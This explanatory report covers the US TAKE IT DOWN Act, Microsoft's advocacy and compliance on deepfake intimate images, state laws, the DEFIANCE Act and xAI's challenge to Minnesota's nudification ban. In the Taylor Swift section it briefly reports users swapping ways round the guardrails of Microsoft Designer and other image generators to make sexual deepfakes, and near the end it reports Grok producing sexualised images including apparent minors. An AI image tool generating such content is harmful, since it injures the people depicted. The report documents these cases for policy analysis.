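# Microsoft's support for the TAKE IT DOWN Act and other US deepfake laws, and its lawsuit over AI-generated intimate images

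## What the TAKE IT DOWN Act prohibits and requires

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means nude or sexual images of an identifiable person shared without their consent. The images may be real, like private photographs a former partner posts online, or fabricated. Many fabricated ones are deepfakes, which are realistic images, videos or recordings of a real person made or altered with artificial intelligence. According to Beck, a reporter for the newsletter Court Watch, high school students were by October 2023 using "nudify" tools to turn ordinary pictures of their classmates into explicit ones.

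The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 made it a US federal crime to publish non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and requires many online platforms to remove it within 48 hours of a valid request. Microsoft endorsed the act. Its vice chair and president, Brad Smith, wrote the foreword to the company's 2024 proposals for laws against abusive AI-generated content. Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit (DCU), a team of lawyers, investigators and engineers, fights cybercrime through civil lawsuits, technical measures and referrals to police.

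### The law before 2025

State legislatures acted on NCII well before Congress did. When the Act passed, nearly every state had legislation against NCII, according to *TAKE IT DOWN Act signed into law*, by NACo, the national association of county governments. But the state laws differed in what they counted as an intimate image and in what a prosecutor had to prove about the offender's state of mind. Where a statute required an intent to harass or harm the victim, someone who posted images for money or amusement had a defence. Many statutes were written when the problem was leaked photographs, and they did not clearly cover fabricated ones.

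States had begun to fill that last gap. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes "a patchwork of criminal deepfake rules in almost every state". But Ohio still had no law specifically on deepfakes in September 2026, according to *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026), an article for the news site 404 Media.

A 2022 federal law let victims sue a person who had disclosed their intimate images. Victims who sue can win money or a court order, but they have to identify the culprit and pursue the case themselves. No federal criminal law specifically covered NCII. Prosecutors could use laws on cyberstalking, extortion or child sexual abuse material when the facts fit, but those laws often didn't cover a single posting of an adult's image.

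Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024. Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, briefly held up the bill over vague wording and potentially overbroad criminal penalties, then relented, Beck reports. The Senate passed it that year, but the House never voted on it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Applauds Presidential Signing of the TAKE IT DOWN Act*. Cruz tried again, and the Senate passed the new bill by unanimous consent on February 13, 2025. The House passed it on April 28 by 409 votes to 2, according to *S. 146*, LegisLetter's page on the bill. President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025. The criminal provisions took effect immediately, while platforms had a year to prepare, the Congressional Research Service explains in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025).

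### The crimes

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) created separate offences for real and fabricated images, and divided each by whether the person depicted is an adult or a minor. All four offences require the offender to use an online service to "knowingly publish" an intimate image of an identifiable individual. A person can be identifiable by their face, likeness or another distinguishing feature, such as a birthmark. The Act uses the 2022 civil law's definition of an intimate image, which covers nudity and sexually explicit conduct.

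For a real image of an adult, a prosecutor has to prove four further things:

1. The publisher knew, or reasonably should have known, that the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the circumstances in which the image came about.
2. The person had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting.
3. What it shows is not a matter of public concern.
4. The publisher intended to cause harm, or the publication did cause harm, whether psychological, financial or reputational.

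Proof of actual harm satisfies the fourth condition, which addresses the intent problem in the state laws. A publisher who wanted only clicks or money is still liable if the publication harms the victim.

For a fabricated image of an adult, which the Act calls a "digital forgery", the prosecutor must prove that the person did not consent to publication. This replaces the first condition, because nobody can have an expectation of privacy in a scene that never took place. The other three conditions stay the same, though the one about voluntary exposure is awkward to apply for the same reason. A reasonable person, viewing the image as a whole, must also find it indistinguishable from an authentic one. The offence therefore does not cover a cartoon or a crude paste-up, even if it humiliates the person depicted.

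Under the Act, agreeing to be photographed, or sending the photograph to a partner, does not by itself count as consent to its publication.

The four conditions do not apply to the offences involving minors. The only test is whether the publisher intends to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire. These offences cover only images, real or fabricated, that older federal statutes do not already treat as child pornography or as obscene depictions of child sexual abuse.

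Threatening to publish is also a crime if the purpose is to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause mental distress. A court may impose a fine, a prison term or both, and the maximum prison terms are as follows.

| Person depicted | Publishing a real or fabricated image | Threatening to publish a real image | Threatening to publish a fabricated image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2 years | 2 years | 18 months |
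| Minor | 3 years | 3 years | 30 months |

A court that convicts someone of publishing must also order restitution to the victim, and the offender forfeits the proceeds and any personal property used in the crime.

The Act's exceptions cover authorised police and intelligence work, and good-faith disclosures to police, in court proceedings, or for medical, scientific or educational purposes. They also cover people who report unlawful content, seek help after receiving an unwanted image, or reasonably intend to help the person shown. People may also publish intimate images of themselves.

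### Prosecutions so far

The first conviction under the act came on April 7, 2026, when James Strahler, a 37-year-old from Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty. Between December 2024 and June 2025, Strahler sent at least six women harassing messages with real and AI-generated nude images of them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. One victim's co-workers received fabricated videos of her having sex with her father. Strahler also used the faces of neighbourhood boys to make sexual videos. His plea covered cyberstalking, producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse, and publishing digital forgeries.

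On September 8, 2026, a court sentenced Strahler to 15 years, Cole reports. The sentence is little evidence of the new law's strength, because nearly all of it was for other crimes. Strahler faced one charge under the Act, for forgeries of adults, which carries at most two years. The Act was also in force for only the last weeks of the harassment. According to Beck, the first victim to go to the police could tell that the AI images of her were fake because they looked glossy and mismatched. But Strahler pleaded guilty, so no jury had to apply the "indistinguishable" standard and decide whether the images would have fooled a reasonable person.

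The next two cases depend on the Act alone. On May 20, 2026, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn announced charges against Cornelius Shannon, 51, of New Jersey, and Arturo Hernandez, 20, of Texas. In *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Shannon published at least 360 albums of deepfake pornography showing about 90 women, which viewers opened millions of times, and that Hernandez published about 113 albums showing about 50 women. The alleged victims include actresses, singers and political figures, and in Hernandez's case private individuals as well. Each man faces up to two years in prison if convicted. If either case goes to trial, the court may hear the first substantial arguments about the Act's conditions on harm and public concern. According to Beck, the Justice Department had filed charges under the Act in at least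 these two cases and Strahler's by July 2026.

Prosecutors have also used the Act against websites. In June 2026 federal agents seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, two domains that carried hundreds of thousands of fabricated sexual images and videos of famous women. This was the first domain seizure under the Act, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. Italian police had alerted US authorities to the site, and French police arrested a suspect in Nice. A seizure warrant needs only probable cause, a far lower standard than a conviction requires, and it can take a site offline while its operator is abroad.

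On October 7, 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice announced a second pair of seizures in *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites* (2026). It had taken two domains linked to NudeLeaksTeens, a site that sold hacked intimate images of women and girls. These seizures should be counted separately because the announcement does not mention the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and the site's stock included child sexual abuse material, which was illegal long before 2025.

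### The removal duty

The second half of the Act concerns platforms. Congress required every "covered platform" to set up a process through which a depicted person, or someone authorised to act for that person, can ask for an image to come down. The platform has to explain the process in a clear and conspicuous notice in plain language. A valid request is in writing and contains:

- a physical or electronic signature;
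- enough information for the platform to find the image;
- a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is not consensual, with any relevant information that helps the platform to judge this;
- contact details.

The person need not swear to any of it or have a court order.

After receiving a valid request, the platform must remove the image as soon as possible and within 48 hours. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove "any known identical copies". This is a modest standard, since a cropped or re-edited version is not identical and the Act does not require platforms to scan for images that nobody has reported. The duty applies to each platform separately, so a victim has to send a request to every platform where the image appears.

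A covered platform is a website, online service or app that serves the public and either primarily provides a forum for user-generated content or publishes, curates, hosts or makes available NCII in the regular course of its business. According to business guidance from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, the first group includes social media, messaging, image and video sharing, and gaming platforms. The second includes sites that specialise in NCII. The Act excludes broadband providers and email. It also excludes services that mostly offer content they have selected themselves, such as a streaming service with a comment box, unless NCII is part of their regular business.

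A platform is not liable for removing an image in good faith, based on facts that make unlawful publication apparent, even if the image turns out to be lawful. The Act does not give similar protection to a platform that leaves a disputed image up, and it gives the person who posted the image no procedure for contesting its removal. Critics of the bill thought this combination would encourage censorship.

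The FTC handles enforcement. The Act treats a failure to "reasonably comply" as a breach of an FTC rule on unfair or deceptive practices, which can lead to civil penalties. It also lets the agency act against non-profit organisations, which are normally outside its jurisdiction.

The duty took effect on May 19, 2026. That day, the FTC (2026) announced a complaints site, TakeItDown.ftc.gov, for people whose requests a platform has ignored or who can't find a way to make one. The week before, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had sent letters to 15 companies, including Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, TikTok and X. The letters reminded the companies of the deadline and did not accuse any of them of wrongdoing.

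On May 20, the FTC sent a sharper set of letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools. In the template, the FTC (2026) wrote that staff had reason to believe the recipient was a covered platform with no proper process for removal requests, asked for a reply within 48 hours, and warned of penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. It added that the letter was not a formal finding that anyone had broken the law. In September the FTC published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which directs users with unanswered requests to the complaints site. As far as is known, the agency had by then issued reminders and warnings and provided a channel for complaints, but had not filed lawsuits or imposed fines.

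### What the Act leaves out

Every crime in the Act involves publishing an intimate image or threatening to publish one, so a person who fabricates a nude picture of a colleague and only keeps it on a phone has not broken this law. Investigators flagged some 2,400 images and videos on Strahler's phone, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The Act applies only to those Strahler published or threatened to publish, though other statutes may cover such a collection, particularly where it shows children.

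The Act also places no duty on the makers of AI models. Its text mentions artificial intelligence only as one way to create a digital forgery. No provision requires a developer to test a model, block certain prompts or keep records. Strahler had installed more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models, and the Act imposed no duty on the companies behind them merely for having built the tools. The FTC's letters to the nudify companies come closest to addressing this, but they rest on the claim that those sites are covered platforms. Even if a court agreed, the removal duty would only require a site to take down the images on it when victims ask, not to stop generating new ones.

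The Act gives victims no private right of action, so they cannot use it to sue the wrongdoer. They can report the publisher to the police and the platform to the FTC, and they can receive restitution if a prosecutor wins a conviction. If the authorities do not take up the case, victims have to turn to other laws, such as the 2022 civil law, which the Act's criminal part expressly leaves in force. Another bill, the DEFIANCE Act, would give victims of sexual deepfakes a right to sue.

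## Microsoft's case for a federal law on intimate images

Microsoft began asking for new laws against deepfakes in February 2024, shortly after news reports linked its image generator to fake nudes of the singer Taylor Swift. By the end of July it had published detailed proposals on non-consensual intimate imagery and endorsed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The Act includes much of what the company wanted but lacks the private right of action that Microsoft had called necessary.

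### The Taylor Swift images

In late January 2024, sexually explicit AI-generated images of Taylor Swift spread on the social network X. *White House deplores ‘alarming’ sexually-explicit AI-generated images of Taylor Swift* (Sink, 2024) reported that the White House wanted Congress to consider legislation. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* traced the images to the message board 4chan and to a Telegram channel where people were using Microsoft Designer to make sexual images of celebrities. Designer generates pictures from written prompts, partly using OpenAI's DALL-E 3 technology. Microsoft added protections to Designer after 404 Media's first report.

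There is good evidence that people tried to use Designer for this kind of abuse. CBS News reported that Graphika, a firm that studies online networks, found a 4chan thread that encouraged users, as a sort of game, to get around the guardrails of DALL-E, Designer and Bing Image Creator. But the reports do not establish which of these three products, if any, made the Swift pictures. Other outlets cited 404 Media for the link to Designer, so their coverage adds little evidence.

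Microsoft never accepted the link, telling GeekWire, a technology news site, that the origin of the images was unclear and that it had strengthened its safety systems "out of extreme caution". Its investigation could not confirm that Designer had made the images, according to DT Next's *Microsoft introduces more protections to AI tool that created Taylor Swift deepfakes*. Thurrott's *Microsoft Designer Adds New Safeguards to Block AI-Generated Porn Deepfakes* reported that the company also said it had found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its filters.

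Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, wrote to Washington state's attorney general and members of Congress that the Swift images were an example of the abuse Jones had worried about. GeekWire reported that Jones had earlier raised concerns about DALL-E 3 with Microsoft and urged OpenAI to withdraw it from public use. Microsoft disputed Jones's account.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called the situation "alarming and terrible" in an NBC interview that week. He spoke first about the industry's duty to build guardrails, then about what law, law enforcement and technology platforms could do together.

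Two weeks later Brad Smith published a six-part plan in Microsoft's *Combating abusive AI-generated content* (2024). It covered safety measures in AI products, labels showing where media came from, enforcement on Microsoft's own services, cooperation with others, updated laws, and public education. Smith gave legislation two sentences and named no bill. He listed "nonconsensual pornography" among the harms but did not mention Swift. The timing suggests the episode increased the company's interest in new laws, but Microsoft has not said so.

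### What Microsoft asked Congress to do

Microsoft made its specific proposals on July 30, 2024, in the body of its white paper *Protecting the Public from Abusive AI-Generated Content*. Smith's foreword highlighted three ideas, with NCII third, after a law on AI-enabled fraud and a duty to label AI-generated content. In *Protecting the public from abusive AI-generated content*, a blog post that reproduced the foreword, Smith called for penalties for creating and distributing NCII, "whether synthetic or not". The post did not name the TAKE IT DOWN Act or any other bill on intimate images.

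To show the harm, the white paper described the case of Cara Hunter, a Northern Irish politician. Shortly before Northern Ireland's 2022 elections, a stranger sent her a 40-second deepfake in which she appeared to perform a sexual act. The clip spread widely, and people harassed her online and propositioned her in the street. She narrowly won her seat. The white paper also cited Graphika's estimate that websites offering fabricated NCII had 24 million unique visitors in September 2023 alone. Its best-known figure, that 96% of deepfakes were pornographic, dates from 2019, before today's image generators existed.

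Microsoft backed two bills to close the gaps in state and federal law. The SHIELD Act, from Senators Amy Klobuchar and John Cornyn, would have made it a federal crime to distribute private intimate images without consent. The Senate had passed it earlier that July, and Microsoft urged the House to follow. Representative Joseph Morelle introduced the Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act in the House to address digitally altered images. It included both a criminal offence and a private right of action, which Microsoft wrote were both necessary to deter offenders and give victims justice.

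Morelle's bill also sought to hold AI services accountable, but exempted those that made voluntary, good-faith efforts to restrict deepfakes and gave victims some recourse. Microsoft called these provisions "common-sense". They would have left nudification apps open to legal action while protecting companies that filter prompts and ban abusers, as Microsoft says it does.

Congress adopted some of these ideas in the TAKE IT DOWN Act and left out others.

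| Microsoft's position in July 2024 | The Act as passed |
|---|---|
| Make it a federal crime to share NCII, real or fabricated | Included |
| Punish creating NCII as well as distributing it | Covers only publishing and threatening to publish |
| Punish knowing conduct without proof of intent to cause distress | Partly included |
| Give victims of deepfakes a private right of action | Not included |
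| Hold AI services accountable, with an exemption for good-faith efforts | Neither the liability nor the exemption |
| Fund police training and support for victims | No funding |

Microsoft made its recommendation on intent in its advice to the states, reasoning that the law should centre on the victim. It did not hold Congress to the same standard. The SHIELD Act, which it endorsed, applied to adults' images only where distribution "causes or is intended to cause harm", according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. The TAKE IT DOWN Act uses much the same test. In practice this comes close to Microsoft's position, since a victim who knows about the images can usually show psychological harm. But a prosecution could still fail if the victim never found out and suffered no other damage. For images of minors, the Act requires proof of an abusive or sexual purpose, which the white paper's standard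 would not require.

The Act's treatment of AI services was more favourable to Microsoft than the company's own proposal. Microsoft had supported a bill that created a liability but exempted careful firms. The Act creates no such liability, so careful and careless developers are in the same position.

The request for money reflected a shortage at the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative (CCRI), a non-profit that runs a helpline for victims. According to the white paper, calls to the helpline rose from 2,670 in 2018 to 6,600 in 2023, and the CCRI did not have the resources to deal with them all.

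### The endorsement and the lobbying record

On the day the white paper came out, Fred Humphries, Microsoft's corporate vice president for US government affairs, endorsed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, supporting federal legislation that would help victims remove harmful content and "punish the perpetrators". His statement appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Broad Coalition Urges Swift Passage of Sen. Cruz’s TAKE IT DOWN Act*, alongside statements from Meta, TikTok, Bumble and IBM. The committee approved the bill unanimously that week.

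The Act that Microsoft endorsed differs from the white paper's proposals on NCII. Half of the Act is a duty on platforms to remove images, which the white paper had not proposed. The Act also lacks the private right of action that the white paper had proposed. Microsoft may have judged that this was the bill with a chance of passing.

Humphries continued to make this argument that autumn. On September 16, Microsoft (2024) replied to fourteen senators who had written to the company about nonconsensual intimate imagery, describing its policies and repeating its support for the SHIELD Act. Microsoft also asked for more money for victims' services, but did not mention the TAKE IT DOWN Act by name.

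In November, Microsoft joined CCRI and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in urging congressional leaders to pass both bills before the session ended. They argued that the law had to cover both real and fabricated images, that many victims cannot afford a civil lawsuit, and that platforms must act once they know about an image.

Federal disclosure forms confirm that Microsoft lobbied on the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Its *Lobbying Report* (2024), filed in October, lists the bill. Its *Lobbying Report* (2025), filed the following July, lists it again, along with the SHIELD Act and "issues related to non-consensual intimate imagery". An unofficial copy of a later filing on Congress.wiki (2025), which matches Microsoft's wording, still lists both bills for the third quarter of 2025, after the TAKE IT DOWN Act had become law. By July 2026, Microsoft's *Lobbying Report* (2026) lists only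 the general subject of non-consensual intimate imagery.

These forms show which bills lobbyists worked on, but not what they said, whom they met or how much effort they put into each bill. Microsoft spent $2.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2024, according to Axios (2024), but that total covers every subject from tax to broadband, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act is one of dozens of items listed.

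Microsoft named the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which created crimes and a removal duty, but its 2024, 2025 and 2026 reports do not mention Morelle's bill or the DEFIANCE Act, both of which would have let victims of deepfakes sue. Its lobbyists may have raised a right to sue under the general heading of NCII.

Microsoft also cannot take much of the credit for the Act's passage. The Senate Commerce Committee's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act List of Supporting Organizations* has 90 entries, including Google, Meta, Adobe and Roblox, police associations, Major League Baseball, and groups as far apart politically as Public Citizen and Heritage Action for America. Before the House vote in April 2025, Meta, Amazon, Google, X and others signed a joint letter urging passage. The committee's *ICYMI*, which reproduced part of the letter, does not list Microsoft as a signatory.

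The bill also met little opposition in Congress. The Congressional Record (2024) shows that nobody objected to taking up the first version when Senator Chuck Schumer brought it to the floor on December 3, 2024. Microsoft's support probably mattered most as part of a wider agreement among large technology companies not to fight the bill. A single senator can block a request for unanimous consent, so organised opposition from the industry might have stopped the bill.

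### Objections to the removal duty

Most critics accepted that Congress should punish people who publish NCII, but they objected to the removal duty. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology, two digital rights groups, argued that the duty would lead platforms to take down lawful speech. *TAKE IT DOWN Act: Addressing Free Speech and Privacy Concerns* (2025), from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, made a similar criticism, calling the bill's scope expansive and its guardrails few.

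The first worry is that people could file false requests to suppress news photographs, satirical images or legal pornography. The Act sets no specific penalty for filing in bad faith. US copyright law has a similar removal system, but it makes people liable for knowingly false claims and lets the person who posted the material contest its removal.

The two-day deadline makes this worse, because a moderator may have to work out whether the person in the picture consented, often with only the requester's word to go on. Since the Act protects only good-faith removals, critics expect platforms, especially small ones, to remove first and to rely on automated filters to catch copies. Filters can recognise an image but cannot distinguish posts that use it to abuse the person shown from posts that report on the abuse.

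The Act exempts email but not private messaging. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipient can read a message, so the provider cannot look for copies of a reported image. The Electronic Frontier Foundation feared that providers would respond by weakening encryption or scanning content on users' devices.

Critics also feared that the FTC would enforce the Act selectively. In March 2025 President Trump told Congress that he would use the law for himself because, he said, nobody got treated worse online. Later that month he dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners. There is no sign so far that the agency has used the Act against political opponents. In May 2026 it sent reminders to both X and its competitors, but that is only weak evidence of even-handed enforcement.

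More than 185 organisations that supported the bill answered some of this criticism in a letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee publicised before the House vote. They wrote that the "narrowly tailored legislation preserves free speech". That fairly describes the criminal offences, which include conditions on harm and public concern. It is less convincing for the removal duty, because a platform must act on a request long before any court applies those conditions.

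The better reply is that delay harms victims. In a statement collected by the Senate Commerce Committee, David's Legacy Foundation, an anti-bullying charity, argued that victims suffer further, perhaps irreversible, damage every minute an image circulates. This is a strong reason for a short deadline, but it does not explain why the Act could not also penalise false requests or let people appeal after the image is taken down.

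Internet Works, a coalition of smaller and medium-sized internet companies, said that committee amendments had made compliance easier for its members. None of these replies directly addresses encryption.

CCRI's position is awkward for Microsoft because the two pressed for the bill together in 2024. In 2025, CCRI welcomed the new criminal offenses but warned that the removal provision could be misused and could end up hurting victims. Microsoft does not appear to have replied publicly to CCRI or the other critics. Its statements on the Act describe the harm to victims and the need for a law, but do not discuss wrongful removals. The closest it has come to a response is the way it chose to comply with the Act.

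### What the Act means for Microsoft's own services

The Act regulates Microsoft because it owns LinkedIn and the software-sharing site GitHub, which both depend on material that users post. It is less clear whether the duty extends to Bing, which mainly points to other people's websites, or OneDrive, which mainly stores private files. Neither is an obvious "forum for user-generated content". Outlook's email service is exempt.

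The extra burden on Microsoft is probably modest. Microsoft already prohibited NCII and had a central portal where victims could report it, as Humphries told the senators in 2024. LinkedIn bans nudity altogether, so it has little reason to dispute a removal request. A small platform that allows adult content has a harder job because it must distinguish consensual images from nonconsensual ones. The Act also does not regulate Designer, the product at the centre of the Swift story, as an image generator.

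In May 2026, as the duty took effect, Microsoft announced two main changes in *Strengthening our approach to tackling non-consensual intimate imagery*. One was a simpler reporting form, which victims or their representatives can use for both real and AI-generated images. The other was wider use of StopNCII.org, a service that helps adults stop their intimate images from spreading.

StopNCII.org uses digital fingerprints called hashes. A victim selects an image on their own phone or computer, and software on the device converts it into a hash, which is a string of characters. Only the hash leaves the device. Participating companies compare it with the hashes of images on their services and can remove any matches. In 2024, Microsoft gave the service a new version of PhotoDNA, a matching technology it developed with Dartmouth College in 2009 to find child sexual abuse material.

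Microsoft first tried the hashes in Bing, announcing the pilot in September 2024. The letter to the senators that month reported action on 268,899 images by the end of August, so the work had evidently started before the announcement. The figure counts images rather than victims, and one picture can appear on many sites. In May 2026 Microsoft extended the matching to its consumer services, including Xbox, OneDrive and the free version of Teams, but it gave no figures for them.

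This goes further than the Act requires. With StopNCII.org, a victim can register an image once, before anyone has posted it, and reach every participating company instead of sending a request to each platform. But the victim needs a copy of the image to make the hash, so someone who has only heard that a classmate is sharing a fake nude cannot register it. A nudification app can also produce a new picture that matches nothing in the database.

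Matching files in OneDrive is also close to what critics worry about, which is automated filtering in private spaces. Microsoft promised human review of reported cases and a way for users to appeal, neither of which the Act requires. An appeal gives users some protection against a false request. But Microsoft also plans to automate removals "where appropriate", and it did not say whether a person will check a hash match before the file is removed.

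## State laws and the other federal measures Microsoft sought

The TAKE IT DOWN Act covered only part of the agenda Microsoft published in July 2024. The company also wanted states to update their laws on sexual images and Congress to legislate on AI-enabled fraud, election deepfakes and labelling. Some legislators have since taken up the question of how far the makers of AI tools should be responsible for what their users create, which Microsoft treated only briefly.

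### What Microsoft asked of the states

Microsoft asked state legislatures to make it a crime to knowingly create or distribute realistic child sexual abuse material, even if AI had generated it. It also asked them to extend their laws on nonconsensual intimate images to cover fabricated ones. One argument for the first request, besides the harm to the person shown, is that investigators who cannot tell a generated child from a real one may spend their time on the wrong images while a real child needs rescuing.

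The volume of this material has grown quickly. Microsoft wrote that the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received 4,700 reports related to AI-generated abuse material in 2023. Through June 2025, the center received more than 440,000, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Reports are an imperfect measure because they also rise when companies look harder.

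States updated their laws by widening existing offences or creating new ones. Indiana's HB 1047 brought AI-generated pictures under the state's crime of distributing an intimate image, while Idaho's HB 575 created an offence for sexually explicit synthetic media. Washington's HB 1999 covered both of the subjects Microsoft had raised, extending the state's child abuse laws to fabricated images of identifiable minors and penalising people who disclose fabricated intimate images.

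Microsoft cited all three laws as examples for other states. But the governors had signed them before the white paper came out, so its praise cannot have helped to pass them. Microsoft may have lobbied or testified for them earlier, but the federal disclosure forms would not show it because they do not cover state-level work.

Microsoft also asked Congress for a clear legal basis for testing whether AI models can be made to produce child abuse material. Developers run such tests to check a model's safeguards, but a tester who gets the model to produce this material may have created something illegal. Microsoft also asked for permission to train detection software on abuse material that companies lawfully retain.

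### The deepfake fraud statute

The first of the three ideas Brad Smith highlighted in the foreword was a federal "deepfake fraud statute". To show the danger, Microsoft described a January 2024 case in which an employee in Hong Kong joined a video call where the company's chief financial officer and the other colleagues were all deepfakes. The company lost $25 million. Microsoft acknowledged that few scams are this elaborate. Americans reported losing $2.7 billion to imposters in 2023, with or without AI, and the median loss was $1,000.

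Microsoft used the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2010 as its model. That law prohibits sending misleading caller information, such as a disguised number, with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can impose civil penalties, prosecutors can seek fines and prison terms, and state attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents.

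Microsoft called this a useful but imperfect template. Its version would prohibit people from knowingly transmitting AI-generated content with the same kinds of intent. The proposal had these parts:

- criminal penalties, with prosecution by the Justice Department;
- civil remedies, including seizure, forfeiture and court orders to stop;
- enforcement by the FCC or the FTC;
- a role for state attorneys general, with a right for federal authorities to intervene in their cases;
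- room for states to pass their own laws against fraudulent synthetic content.

Someone who clones an executive's voice to steal money already commits fraud under federal law, and Microsoft accepted that Congress could amend the existing statutes rather than pass a new one. The gain would therefore come mostly from enforcement, because more authorities could act and they could choose a civil penalty where a prosecution would be excessive.

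The phrase "cause harm" is the weak point because it could cover people who are not fraudsters. A satirist who makes a fake video to damage a politician's reputation arguably intends harm, and so does someone who sends a humiliating deepfake to a colleague. Microsoft wanted exceptions for parody and satire in election law but did not suggest any here.

When Microsoft made the proposal, it said no pending bill addressed this precise issue. The TAKE IT DOWN Act did not address it either. Microsoft also listed steps that needed no new law, such as having the US Sentencing Commission recommend longer sentences for fraudsters who use synthetic content.

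### Election deepfakes and labels

Microsoft backed the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a bipartisan bill from Senator Klobuchar and three colleagues. It would have banned materially deceptive AI-generated depictions of federal candidates in political advertising, with exceptions for satire and news reporting. Microsoft recommended that states adopt similar bans or disclosure rules, and urged the Federal Election Commission to issue guidance before the 2024 vote. Congress did not pass the bill before its session ended in January 2025. The commission declined to write a new rule, saying its existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applied whatever technology a campaign used.

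Under its labelling proposal, Microsoft wanted Congress to require AI providers to attach provenance data to synthetic content. This data shows where a file came from and whether someone has edited it. Microsoft also wanted Congress to prohibit people from deceptively removing the data, and supported a provision by Senator Mark Warner on this. Microsoft helped develop C2PA, the leading technical standard, but advised against making any particular standard compulsory.

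Labels can help against fraud and election deepfakes, which work by deceiving people. They help much less with NCII, because a fabricated nude humiliates the person it shows even if every viewer knows it is fake. The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not require labels.

### Who should be liable

The newer laws and proposals differ mainly in whom they hold responsible.

| Law or proposal | Who is liable | Who enforces it |
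|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, crimes | People who publish NCII or threaten to | Federal prosecutors |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, removal duty | Platforms that do not act on valid requests | FTC |
| Deepfake fraud statute (proposed) | People who transmit AI content to defraud or harm | Federal agencies, prosecutors, state attorneys general |
| DEFIANCE Act (passed by the Senate only) | People who make, share or solicit sexual deepfakes | Victims |
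| Minnesota's nudification ban (on hold) | Companies whose tools let users nudify photographs | State attorney general, victims |

The person who makes or publishes an image is most obviously to blame, but someone has to find them. Platforms are easy to find, though they can act only once the image is in circulation. Toolmakers can prevent the image from being made, but people also use their tools to make vast numbers of lawful pictures, and the user decides what to ask for.

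### The DEFIANCE Act

The DEFIANCE Act would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue in federal court. They could sue anyone who knowingly made or shared the image, asked for and received it, or held it intending to share it, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), which draws on the bill's text and the official summary. The defendant must have known that the person did not consent, or recklessly ignored the possibility. Labelling the image as fake would not be a defence.

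The bill sets damages at $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake is connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Victims could instead claim their actual losses plus the defendant's profits. They would have ten years to sue from the day they discover the image or turn 18, whichever is later. Courts could let them use a pseudonym, which matters because an ordinary lawsuit would link their names to the images in a public record.

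The Senate passed the bill on January 13, 2026, but it then stalled in the House. CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) reported that Hilton, a media personality, went to the Capitol on November 17 to ask for a vote. The House had still not voted by early December. Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* warns that supporters will have to start again if the House doesn't act before Congress adjourns.

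In *Taking down my deepfakes isn’t enough*, Hilton (2026) reported finding more than 105,000 sexual deepfakes of herself and getting more than 74,000 removed. She argued that removal leaves the victim to do the work while the perpetrator faces no consequences. Hilton has a commercial interest in the subject as chief advocacy officer of Loti, a company that helps people find and remove such images. But the bill she was promoting would not obviously create demand for Loti's service, and she identifies a real gap in the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

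A right to sue is still of little use against an anonymous culprit. More than half of victims do not know who targeted them, according to testimony that the Minnesota Attorney General's Office cites. This is partly why Minnesota's legislators sought to restrict the tools used to make these images.

### Minnesota's ban and xAI's challenge

In February 2026 three women told a Minnesota House committee that a man they had trusted had used AI to make pornographic images of them. One said he had taken a family photograph from her private Facebook account and had targeted more than 80 other women. The legislature passed the state's ban on nudification technology 197 to 1 across both chambers, according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). The governor signed it on May 7, and it took effect on August 1.

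The law bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users "nudify" a picture of an identifiable person. This means producing an image that shows an intimate part the original did not show, realistically enough for a reasonable person to believe it belongs to the person pictured. The ban applies even if nobody publishes the image. The law exempts work that depends on a human creator's own substantial skill, such as manual photo editing. Companies face civil penalties of up to $500,000 per violation, and victims can sue for damages.

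Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot and its image tool Grok Imagine, sued on July 27. The company had become the most prominent target of this kind of legislation. One study estimated that Grok's image-editing feature produced about 3 million sexualised images in its first 11 days on X, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. "Sexualised" is a broader category than the one in Minnesota's law, so the estimate does not show how many the ban would have covered.

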